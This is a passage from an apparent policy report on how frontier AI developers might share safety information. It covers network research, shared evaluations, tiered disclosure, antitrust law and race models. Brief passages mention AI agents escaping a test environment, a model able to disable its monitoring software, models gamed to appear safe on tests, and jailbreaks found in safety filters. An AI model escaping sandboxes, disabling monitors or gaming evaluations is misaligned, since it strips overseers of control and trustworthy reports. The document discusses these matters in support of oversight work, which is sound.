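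Uzzi then used union records to see which contractors survived. Of 484 contractors, 125 closed during 1991, and he had full data on 479. He measured closeness by squaring the share of a contractor's work that went to each manufacturer and adding the squares. A contractor with shares of 40%, 50% and 10% scores 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.42. One that works for a single manufacturer scores 1, and one that spreads its work across many manufacturers scores close to 0. With other factors held constant, the predicted failure rate was 27% for contractors with the lowest scores and 14% for those with the highest.

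In these data, a contractor was more likely to fail if its manufacturers spread their orders very thinly or concentrated them on a few contractors. The contractor's own close ties did not become harmful at any point. Risk was lowest, by Uzzi's coefficients, at a score of about 0.26, roughly what a manufacturer gets by giving half its work to one contractor and scattering the rest. The predicted failure rate was about 7% for contractors that had close ties, belonged to a business group based on family or friendship, and worked for manufacturers with this sort of mixture. It was about 24% for contractors with none of the three.

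Uzzi argues that firms in a closed network stop hearing about new methods because none of them deals with outsiders. He cites earlier research linking such networks to the decline of steelmaking in the Ruhr and watchmaking in Switzerland. Loyalty can also lead firms to support a partner for longer than they can afford. In *Social Structure and Competition in Interfirm Networks* (1997), a later article based on the same 23 firms, Uzzi again found that the benefits of closeness rise only up to a threshold. Beyond it, firms become vulnerable to outside shocks or cut off from outside information.

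The survival figures cover one trade in one city for one year. Uzzi acknowledges that they cannot show whether close ties kept contractors in business or whether reliable contractors attracted close ties. The result for the manufacturers' other ties is also weaker than the result for a contractor's own ties. It is statistically significant on a one-sided test but would narrowly miss significance on the more common two-sided test.

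The research suggests that AI developers should pay attention to who else their partners talk to. In the first stage of the Forum's agreement, the six members were all partners with one another, which resembles Uzzi's closed circle. But they also deal with outside evaluators, universities and government testers, who can bring in ideas the six have missed.

### What chemical companies gained from connected partners

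Research on the chemical industry gives more support to close-knit groups. According to one theory, a company does best with partners who also work with each other, because they develop trust and word of cheating spreads quickly. According to an opposing theory, it should choose partners who have no contact with each other, because each will bring different news.

To test them, Ahuja followed 97 leading chemical companies in Western Europe, Japan and the United States from 1981 to 1991 (*Collaboration Networks, Structural Holes, and Innovation*, 2000). He identified 268 joint ventures and 152 agreements to do research or share technology. He compared each company's partnerships with the patents it applied for the following year, allowing for differences in research spending, size and other factors.

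Companies whose partners were unconnected obtained fewer patents. Ahuja thinks trust mattered more than variety because the partners were competitors, who could steal technology or put second-rate resources into a joint project. He expects the opposite where quick access to varied information matters most, as it did for a design consultancy that carried ideas between industries. For AI developers, trust matters more when they hand over a working jailbreak, and variety matters more when they want to hear about a kind of attack that none of them has seen.

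Ahuja also found limits to the benefits of contacts. For a company with five direct partners and 20 indirect contacts (companies it could reach only through its partners), having about five more partners was associated with a 23% higher rate of patenting, while having about 27 more indirect contacts was associated with a rate only 4% higher. Indirect contacts also mattered less to companies with more partners. Having 20 of them was associated with a rate about 3% higher for a company with five partners and less than 2% higher for one with six. By the same coefficients, the benefit of indirect contacts would disappear at a little over seven partners.

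Ahuja offers two reasons for this. A company with many partners has already heard most of the news, and it may be less able to absorb more. Only the second reason is overload, and his data cannot distinguish between them.

The chemical industry was also much less connected than the Forum's members. Even in 1990, when the industry was most connected, only 5.7% of the possible ties between companies existed, while all six members of the Forum belong to the same channel. Ahuja's results support choosing partners who know each other, but they cannot show what happens when every company in a group is tied to every other. Patents also measure invention, and an inventive company isn't necessarily a careful one.

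### How shared tests and standards become hard to leave

AI developers can become locked in to a shared test as well as a partner. Once several companies use the same test, they can compare their models, and each can compare its new models with its old ones. Engineers build software around the test, auditors learn to run it, and officials start to cite the scores. A company that switches to a better test loses these comparisons and has to explain why its results no longer match anyone else's.

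The more companies share a test, the harder it is for them to switch to a better one. Suppose a company values comparing results with each other company at 1 and using a better test at 2.5. In a group of three, it gets 2 by staying with the old test and 2.5 by switching alone, so it switches. In a group of six, staying is worth 5, and switching is worth more only if at least four companies switch together. In a group of twenty, eighteen would have to switch. The companies may all prefer the new test and still keep the old one because each is waiting for the others.

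Meanwhile, the old test may be becoming less reliable. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) warn that developers may train on a widely available test, either by accident because the questions are online or deliberately to pass an audit. They compare deliberate cheating with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Even developers who never train on a test will tend to drop training methods whose models fail it, so over time the field could come to favour methods that produce models that only appear safe. The paper suggests keeping some tests private, which would also help companies notice when the common test has stopped working.

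Using several methods side by side makes it easier to give one up. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of AI. Participants largely agreed that the field needs several models of risk rather than one. If models built on different assumptions agree, people can be more confident in the result, and if they disagree, the difference shows which assumptions matter. Shared components can save effort and make results easier to compare, but someone has to maintain and update them. Participants also worried that risk modelling and AI testing have too few resources to keep up with new risks. This shortage makes it harder to run several tests in parallel, especially for a small developer.

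### Narrow categories and limits on use

The Frontier Model Forum relies on the narrow scope of its agreement to prevent overload, and it expects members to stay involved longer if the channel doesn't waste their time. The agreement also limits how recipients may use reports. A company worried about helping a competitor has less reason to hold back a report if the recipient may use it only for safety, provided that the recipient follows the rule.

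In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, suggested that developers share the results of alignment tests more freely than those of capability tests. They worried that if a company saw a competitor's capability results before release, it might rush out its own product or cut back on safety to catch up. They also warned that test questions and methods for drawing out dangerous abilities could help someone build or misuse a dangerous model.

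Shevlane and colleagues sketched a policy under which a developer would promptly tell the others about any unexpected or important alignment problem. It would describe the model's training only in outline, unless a whole class of training methods was causing the problem. It would report a dangerous capability only if the model passed a threshold, which could be set high to avoid revealing details. It would share further information only once the model was in use.

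The distinction is harder to apply now that AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves. An account of how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026 describes an alignment failure, but it also shows competitors what those agents can do. Some developers have also become more open about capabilities. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model before releasing it, including a large improvement in hacking ability. The 2023 proposal is still a useful default for details of how a company trained a model, which competitors could copy more easily than a test score.

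### More detail for fewer recipients

A company can also give some recipients more detail than others, which is called tiered disclosure. Charnock and colleagues recommend it for models that developers use internally, for example to write code or do AI research. The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements would get the sensitive details, such as how much computing power a company devotes to these models. Some information could go to auditors and regulators first and to the public after a short delay.

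Their proposal concerns disclosure to outsiders, but competitors could use the same method with each other. Suppose a developer finds that its model can disable the software that monitors it. The developer could tell the public that it had found and fixed a monitoring failure, give other developers a description of the behaviour and a test for it, and show an outside evaluator the training records and full logs. The other developers could then check their own models without seeing how the first developer trains its systems.

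A few recent cases suggest that a trusted recipient with deep access can find a lot. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers with access to unreleased versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety filters found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. Nobody has compared these results with what more outsiders with less access would have found. The cases do show that a company can let outsiders study its defences closely without revealing those defences to competitors.

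Tiers also give the sender a good deal of control, because a company can keep embarrassing facts in the most restricted tier and say that security requires it. Charnock and colleagues accept that summaries limit damage to a company's public reputation but cannot stop the full version from alarming a regulator. They think companies should want problems found early anyway. That is probably true of dangerous flaws, but less so of practices that save the company money. An outside evaluator who can challenge the choice of tier would make the system more credible.

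### Expiry and review dates

Common standards can include a date on which they lapse unless the members renew them. In the example of the six companies and the better test, each company hesitates to move first. An expiry date partly solves that problem because all six have to reconsider the test at the same time. It also lets a company propose a change without seeming to back out of a promise. The White House Accord has deadlines, but none for reviewing or ending a standard.

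If standards expire, a company that finds one expensive could refuse to renew it, and auditors and customers would find it hard to rely on a standard that lapses every few months. A review date is safer, since the old rule stays in force until the members agree on a new one, but it reduces lock-in less. A sensible compromise might be to let individual tests expire quickly, so that companies can replace those that are no longer useful, while keeping the duty to test in force.

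### What narrow channels leave out

Supporters of broader sharing reply that nobody can list the important dangers in advance. Shevlane and colleagues make a similar point about testing, arguing that people cannot foresee every route to an extreme harm, especially when a capable model may find its own. Jackson and colleagues add that any risk model covers only some possible scenarios, so it may underestimate the risk. Coverage is incomplete even in computer security, which has well-developed lists of attack methods, and there is little history to draw on for loss of control over AI.

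A narrow channel has the same weakness, and so does a filter. The filter in the table loses one important item in ten, probably most often the strange ones that nobody thought to put in a category. The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that an open-ended search can find things a developer would miss, since OpenAI said that some of Anthropic's scenarios would not have occurred to it.

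A channel could reserve some room for items that fit no category. If each member could send two a week, a company would receive ten extra items a week in a group of six and 38 in a group of twenty. A team that can check 100 could manage either number, as long as the filter handled the other items. The reserve would lose its value if members used it for routine material, so the hub would have to monitor what they sent.

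Newcomers are a harder problem. A small developer may have few safety staff and so the most to gain from other companies' warnings, but it has little to offer in return and no record of keeping secrets. The dress firms Uzzi studied had the same difficulty. Manufacturers rarely tried a contractor they did not know, and one executive guessed that about one in ten would be any good. New relationships usually began when someone both sides trusted introduced them. One firm owner cut fabric for a struggling manufacturer at 40 cents a garment instead of 80 because a mutual friend had asked him to help her, and a lasting partnership followed.

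The Forum plans to open its channel to more companies, and it or an outside auditor could then make that sort of introduction. A newcomer could start with finished fixes and tests, then receive working attack details once an auditor had checked its security. The current members would have to agree to this, and they might refuse either because a badly protected newcomer could leak their secrets or because a well-informed one might take their customers. If someone other than the members applied published entry requirements, it would be easier to tell whether the members had kept a company out for security or commercial reasons.

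## The view that competitors should not coordinate, and what competition law allows

People who oppose coordination on safety worry about how the leading companies would use the power to exclude competitors, for example from warnings about a danger. Most accept that developers may tell one another about attacks, but object when competitors agree on standards, release dates or the pace of development. Many see the slowdown proposals of 2026 as an attempt by the leaders to protect their position. The opponents' objections are partly legal, because American competition law, usually called antitrust law, rests on a similar suspicion of agreements between competitors.

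### How an agreement could protect the leaders

Safety requirements cost a small company relatively more than a large one. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column hostile to Anthropic, points out that an audit is a fixed cost that a startup cannot easily absorb. If a yearly audit costs $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, and one with $100 million spends 20%. Rule-makers can spare small companies by covering only the most capable models, but a startup then meets the cost just as it becomes a serious competitor. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article of July 2026, says the leading companies may also have helped set the threshold, which would give them influence over when a competitor's model can pass it.

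A safety rule agreed among the leading companies could shut out developers of open models. Suppose the rule requires developers to monitor their users and withdraw any model that proves dangerous. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot do either, because the copies are on other people's computers, whereas a company that runs its model on its own servers can. The requirement might be sensible, since nobody can recall a dangerous open model, but it would also take some of the cheapest competing products off the market. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term commercial threat to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies that wrote such a rule could profit greatly from it even if their safety concerns were sincere.

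An agreement to slow down could also save the companies money, because they could all postpone spending on the next round of training without losing customers to one another. Townhall puts Anthropic's losses from 2021 through 2025 at $10 billion to $15 billion, and OpenAI's expected loss for 2026 at about $14 billion. Companies losing this much would have a financial reason to want a slower race even if their models were perfectly safe, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether safety or money had persuaded them. Some of the large companies also own stakes in their competitors, which may make them less willing to compete. AI Central reports that Microsoft holds roughly 27% of OpenAI, and that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

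Critics also expect private arrangements to replace public oversight. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, questioned the independence of METR, which Amodei had named as a suitable outside evaluator. The American Conservative notes that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

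These connections do not show that METR is lenient, and its researcher David Rein found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring. But a company can replace an evaluator it chose more easily than it could remove a public inspector.

### Where the critics disagree

Critics agree more about what companies should not do than about what should happen instead. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. At Georgetown University on 15 September 2026, he said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, he also described the combination as "moat-digging".

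The combination worries him because each request makes the other more valuable. Leaders that slow down by private agreement risk losing their position to companies outside it. Townhall estimates that Meta's open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so Meta might catch up during a long pause. A law that bound Meta too would remove that risk. A company that made both requests could therefore be trying to keep its lead at lower cost. But it would make the same requests if it believed that only a slowdown covering everyone would work, so the requests alone do not show its motive.

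Ferguson does not think the developers are already behaving like a cartel. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August he called competition among them "pretty ferocious" and took the falling cost of building a competitive model as a good sign. He was more concerned about monopolies in chips, energy and construction.

Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, thinks existing laws are enough to deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Her approach depends on agencies and courts being willing to enforce those laws against AI companies. Zuckerberg thinks each company should answer for its own products, but he doesn't say who would hold it to account. Townhall's columnist would rely on product liability, because its cost grows with the harm a product does rather than falling equally on every company. Sacks opposes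 both a waiver and a regulatory framework designed by the companies.

Some critics would let the companies talk under supervision. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse, but also propose a structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Gomez mainly objects to who writes the rules.

The critics also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer in a lawsuit against four of the developers, believes AI could kill everyone if private agreements between those companies control its safety.

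Holding each company liable for its own products works best when courts can trace the harm and the company can pay for it. Askell and colleagues doubted that liability puts much pressure on AI developers. That pressure is even weaker for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Regulators who inspect models before release could fill some of that gap, but the Townhall columnist fears that the leading companies would capture those regulators too. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years.

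### Project Glasswing

The argument about exclusion gained a real example in 2026, when Anthropic decided who could use a model it considered too dangerous to release. In an April article in ProMarket, a competition policy publication, Madhavi Singh writes that the model, Claude Mythos, found thousands of security flaws in a single day. Some were in every major operating system and web browser, and human experts had missed them for decades. The model could also carry out an entire cyberattack by itself.

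Anthropic set up a consortium called Project Glasswing and gave its members early access solely to find and fix flaws. More than 40 companies joined, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. They also agreed to share sensitive information and good practices with one another. OpenAI, Meta, Oracle and many smaller security companies were not members. Singh presumes that Anthropic did not count the absent technology companies as operators of critical internet infrastructure, but she could not establish how it applied that criterion.

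Singh thinks the consortium may break antitrust law in two ways. Members might be jointly refusing to deal with outsiders, which courts sometimes treat as unlawful without further inquiry. For example, Google could secure its browser while makers of competing browsers waited, which would leave them more exposed once the public could use the model. Exchanging technical data might also lead members to behave alike in the market. The Justice Department has taken the position that exchanging information can be illegal even if nobody fixes a price.

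Singh is also wary of the safety justification. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early model, because it was potentially too dangerous, but the large-scale harm OpenAI feared did not follow. Some critics regard the secrecy around Mythos as marketing.

The main reply is that a tool for finding flaws helps whoever gets it first. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone on the same day, attackers could have started using it as early as the people repairing the software. The release had to begin with a limited group, and companies whose software runs much of the internet were a reasonable choice. Some of the benefits also reach outsiders, because when a member repairs a widely used open-source component, competitors that use it are safer too.

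The law is also generally much harsher on competitors that agree to shut someone out than on one seller that chooses its own customers. If Anthropic alone picked the members, the charge of a joint boycott looks fairly weak. It would be stronger if, for example, CrowdStrike had helped keep other security companies out.

These replies justify giving access only to defenders that Anthropic can trust, but not choosing mostly large companies. A small browser maker with good security needs the tool just as much. Published entry criteria and a short period of exclusive access would preserve most of the safety benefit with less harm to competition.

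Singh suggests that the Justice Department review the arrangement. It could limit how long exclusive access lasts and confine the exchange to security risks. It could also check that members do not use Mythos to improve their commercial products and do not turn their shared practices into a standard that keeps others out. She mentions a planned information-sharing center for AI security under the Department of Homeland Security as a more public alternative.

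### How American law judges an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains how it would apply to AI developers that slowed down together.

A court would first ask whether the companies made an agreement. A company that delays its own model over safety concerns has not broken Section 1, even if its competitors later do the same. But a court may infer an agreement from meetings, messages and public statements, even without a signed contract.

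If there is an agreement, the court considers what kind it is. Some kinds are unlawful *per se*, which means the companies cannot defend them by explaining their reasons. Price fixing is the best-known example. Agreements to limit output, including limits on developing or supplying a product, are usually unlawful *per se* too. Courts treat such agreements this way because they are very likely to harm competition, as the Supreme Court explained in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*.

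Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A joint research project may slightly reduce competition between two companies while producing something neither could have made alone. Under the rule of reason, the companies can at least argue that the project is worthwhile.

A safety benefit does not automatically count in that comparison. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", since Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public.

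AI developers that agreed to slow down would be making nearly the same argument, but about speed instead of price. Joint testing would be easier to defend, because they could say that it gives customers better products while the companies continue to compete. The decision therefore leaves room for safety work that improves what companies sell, but little for the claim that competition itself is too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about a monitored pause triggered by a failed safety test, since the risks are catastrophic and mostly fall on people outside any transaction, but he would not expect a company's lawyers to rely on that.

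The penalties are a further reason for caution. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses and sue on behalf of millions of customers. State attorneys general can bring their own cases even when the federal government decides not to.

### Four arrangements compared

Legal risk generally rises as companies move from exchanging technical facts to making business decisions together. The table applies Felstead's and Mondaq's distinctions to four arrangements.

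| Arrangement | What the companies agree to do | Likely legal treatment | What would add to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing an attack method | Pass on technical details and defences | Rule of reason, low risk | Including costs, customers or release plans |
| A common test | Run the same test and compare results | Rule of reason, usually low to moderate risk | Using the pass mark to keep challengers out |
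| A joint release delay | Release nothing before a certain date | High risk, possibly unlawful in itself | Setting the date together and penalising early release |
| An agreed pause | Stop developing certain models until they meet a condition | Highest risk, possibly unlawful in itself | Binding promises that cover most of the market |

A shared test is the hardest to classify because its effect depends on how companies use the results. It mainly provides information if each company decides for itself what to do about a bad score, but it determines which models reach the market if all of them promise to withhold any model that fails.

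Small differences in design also matter for release delays. Each company could decide on its own to give outside testers 30 days with every new model before release. The delay might be the same as under an agreement to wait 30 days, but each company could shorten it at any time. That freedom makes the arrangement legally safer than an agreement but less reliable as a safety measure.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose the most detailed scheme for a pause, as Felstead reports. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop developing similar models. They would all resume once they had dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

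Felstead finds little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to stop, and a great deal if the companies sign an agreement. A middle option is for each company to contract separately with the same auditor, which would run the tests and decide when work pauses. He thinks this would be easier to defend than a signed agreement, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

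Companies cannot easily design a pause that would hold without increasing their risk under competition law. A pause is more likely to hold if companies make firm commitments, notify each other, check compliance and punish cheating, but Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

An older example is OpenAI's promise in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that a promise to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision. But assisting the other project would probably need its consent, and the two would then have an agreement that restricts output.

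European Union law is similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including by limiting technical development. It allows an agreement that promotes technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions go no further than necessary, and substantial competition remains. According to a passage Felstead quotes, the EU expects research cooperation to work best when partners bring complementary skills or assets. Two developers with different testing expertise would fit that description better than several developers that agreed to stop work.

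### Ways to get legal certainty in advance

Companies that want to cooperate can seek protection before they start. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. This assurance covers technical material, such as the signature of an attack or a defensive measure, but not exchanges about prices, output or business plans. A warning about a jailbreak falls fairly well within it, but as Mondaq notes, the statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development.

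The statement is also only guidance on how the agencies intend to use their own powers. Private plaintiffs can still sue, although a court may find the guidance persuasive. An exemption gives much stronger protection, but only Congress can create one. It did so in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects exchanges of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. Felstead sees some merit in applying the Act's existing wording to safety research but would prefer an explicit exemption for the risks of frontier models. A jailbreak that produces malware fits that wording more easily than a model's tendency to deceive its own developer does.

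A company with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department expedited several of these letters for suppliers that wanted to work together on protective equipment and medication. A favorable letter does not rule out later action, but Singh considers it a strong sign that none will follow. Having to describe their plans to the agency that could prosecute them may deter some companies.

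The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge a qualifying project under the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses rather than triple that amount. Shared testing and safety research could qualify. But the statute excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect an agreement among companies to pause development. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the statute to allow restrictions tied to a specific danger, with a time limit and a public process for review.

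The agencies have offered no general guidance on collaboration between competitors since December 2024, when they withdrew guidelines that described "safety zones" for low-risk projects. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance and took comments until May. They had not issued a replacement by July, according to AI Central.

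A submission from the International Center for Law & Economics recommended a 25% market-share threshold for research collaborations. If the threshold applied to the partners' combined share, it would help small developers but probably not the three companies planning the Standards Authority.

Legal uncertainty probably discourages some cooperation that courts would allow. Felstead suggests this uncertainty may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* observed in August 2026 that American companies were not working together against distillation. But companies can also use the law as a respectable excuse for withholding information they would rather not share.

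### The waiver dispute of 2026

Amodei wrote in his essay of 12 September that the government would not have to join the companies' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) describes this as a request for permission for competitors to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, however, reported that the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption.

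Two days after the essay, by contrast, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and said he saw no need for a waiver.

The two companies may both have been right, since they were partly talking about different things. Existing law usually allows competitors to discuss threats and testing. Agreeing to limit the pace of AI development is legally much riskier, and Lehane's remarks about safety talks do not show that OpenAI thought such an agreement would be legal.

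The Justice Department showed little interest in a special exemption, but Stanley Woodward, the Associate Attorney General, who was running its antitrust division, invited the developers to bring him specific concerns and promised that they "would get a meeting". He also referred to the 2014 cybersecurity statement, and the department was reportedly considering updated guidance. His predecessor Jonathan Kanter also saw no need for an exemption, because the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security.

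Kanter added that companies do not have to coordinate to make safe products. That is true of a company's own models, but it does not address Amodei's worry about accidents at other companies.

The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins draws a similar distinction. The firm considers joint safety tests and threat sharing lawful, but thinks the rule of reason is a fragile defence for an agreement to slow innovation. The article also presents it as odd that Trump had leading developers sign the White House Accord on 29 September but gave them no immunity from lawsuits over working out standards together.

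### The subscribers' lawsuit

By then, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini had sued. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in California on 18 September, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent individual Americans who have bought subscriptions to these services since 12 September, according to Arab 48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026).

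The plaintiffs seek triple damages and an injunction against joint limits on the pace of development, on computing and training capacity, or on release dates. If a slowdown reduced the value of a subscription by $1 a month, for example, a million subscribers would lose $12 million in a year, and triple damages would come to $36 million.

The plaintiffs base their case almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the supportive replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the filing contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that their decision to go ahead without one shows intent.

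If courts accepted that reasoning, companies might become reluctant to ask whether a plan is legal, even though the business review process is meant to encourage them to ask. The plaintiffs' larger difficulty is proving that an agreement exists. Several executives endorsed the idea of slowing down, but no one has published terms that bind the companies to one another. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers received less than they would have without the agreement.

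SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and move it to arbitration. On 27 October, the plaintiffs asked the judge to refuse (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge denied the request for separation, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). The suit was still a proposed class action at that point.

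### From waivers to legislation

Most of the antitrust experts in a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, sided with the officials who oppose an exemption. The survey, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked selected experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate new capabilities for safety reasons. The most common answer was to oppose a formal exemption but ask for guidance from the agencies. Several experts favoured business review letters, and one added that the replies would have to be prompt.

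The experts disagreed more about whether the law can take safety into account. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected that agencies lack the expertise to weigh safety against lost competition, and that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids them to try. A third preferred regulation in advance, because the leading developers had shown that their own incentives would not make AI safe. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

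Amodei has since set out principles for legislation that would replace an agreement between companies with a government order. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a critical commentary, he wants mandatory testing by agencies or organisations they license, and a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI. He also wants the government to be able to block the release and internal training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Felstead thinks a legal duty to stop would be the cleanest solution to the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors.

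Companies can also slow down without waiting for Congress. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the heads of both companies cited their companies' recent pauses when they called for stricter rules.

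The subscribers who sued do not object to a company choosing to delay on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported. But legislation would not satisfy critics who fear regulatory capture, because a law can keep out competitors as effectively as a private agreement and is harder to challenge in court.

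## Does knowing a rival's progress slow the race or speed it up?

Companies that slow down, whether by law, by agreement or by choice, will each want to know what their competitors are doing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought so. Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". A company that could see its competitors' progress would know whether they were keeping to an agreement. It would also know how closely they were following, which might tempt it to cut corners to stay ahead.

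Researchers have studied this question with mathematical models of races and reached different answers. One reason is that transparency (how soon and how accurately one developer can see what another is doing) covers two kinds of knowledge. A company may learn how capable its competitor is or whether it has slowed down.

### Why knowing a rival's capability can raise the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

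A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If the winner succeeds, the other teams get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower gets (1 − *e*)*s* by letting it win. To catch up, the follower must cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, and winning at that level is worth *s* − Δ. Catching up is not worthwhile if

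*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader therefore sets its safety level no higher than its lead divided by the enmity, Δ/*e*. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% risk of disaster. At the same enmity, it can be completely safe if its lead is 0.5 or more.

Teams that know only their own capability cannot tell whether the race is close. A capable team expects to win, so it takes more precautions, and the risk is high only when every team is weak. The table shows the probability of disaster with two teams, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

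| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 0.5, enmity 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| µ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| µ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 2, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A higher µ means that capability matters more and corner-cutting matters less. Ignorance is safest in every row, but developers that run detailed tests on their own models have a fair idea of their own capability, so the last two columns are the useful comparison for them. Learning about the other team increases the danger when µ is 2 but reduces it when µ and enmity are both 0.5.

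Close ties could also make developers less hostile to each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects to reduce enmity. Suppose µ is 2 and two hostile teams that know only their own capabilities form a partnership that reveals them to each other. The risk falls from 33% to 23% if the partnership also halves their enmity, but rises to 42% if they stay just as hostile.

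### How much a small lead is worth

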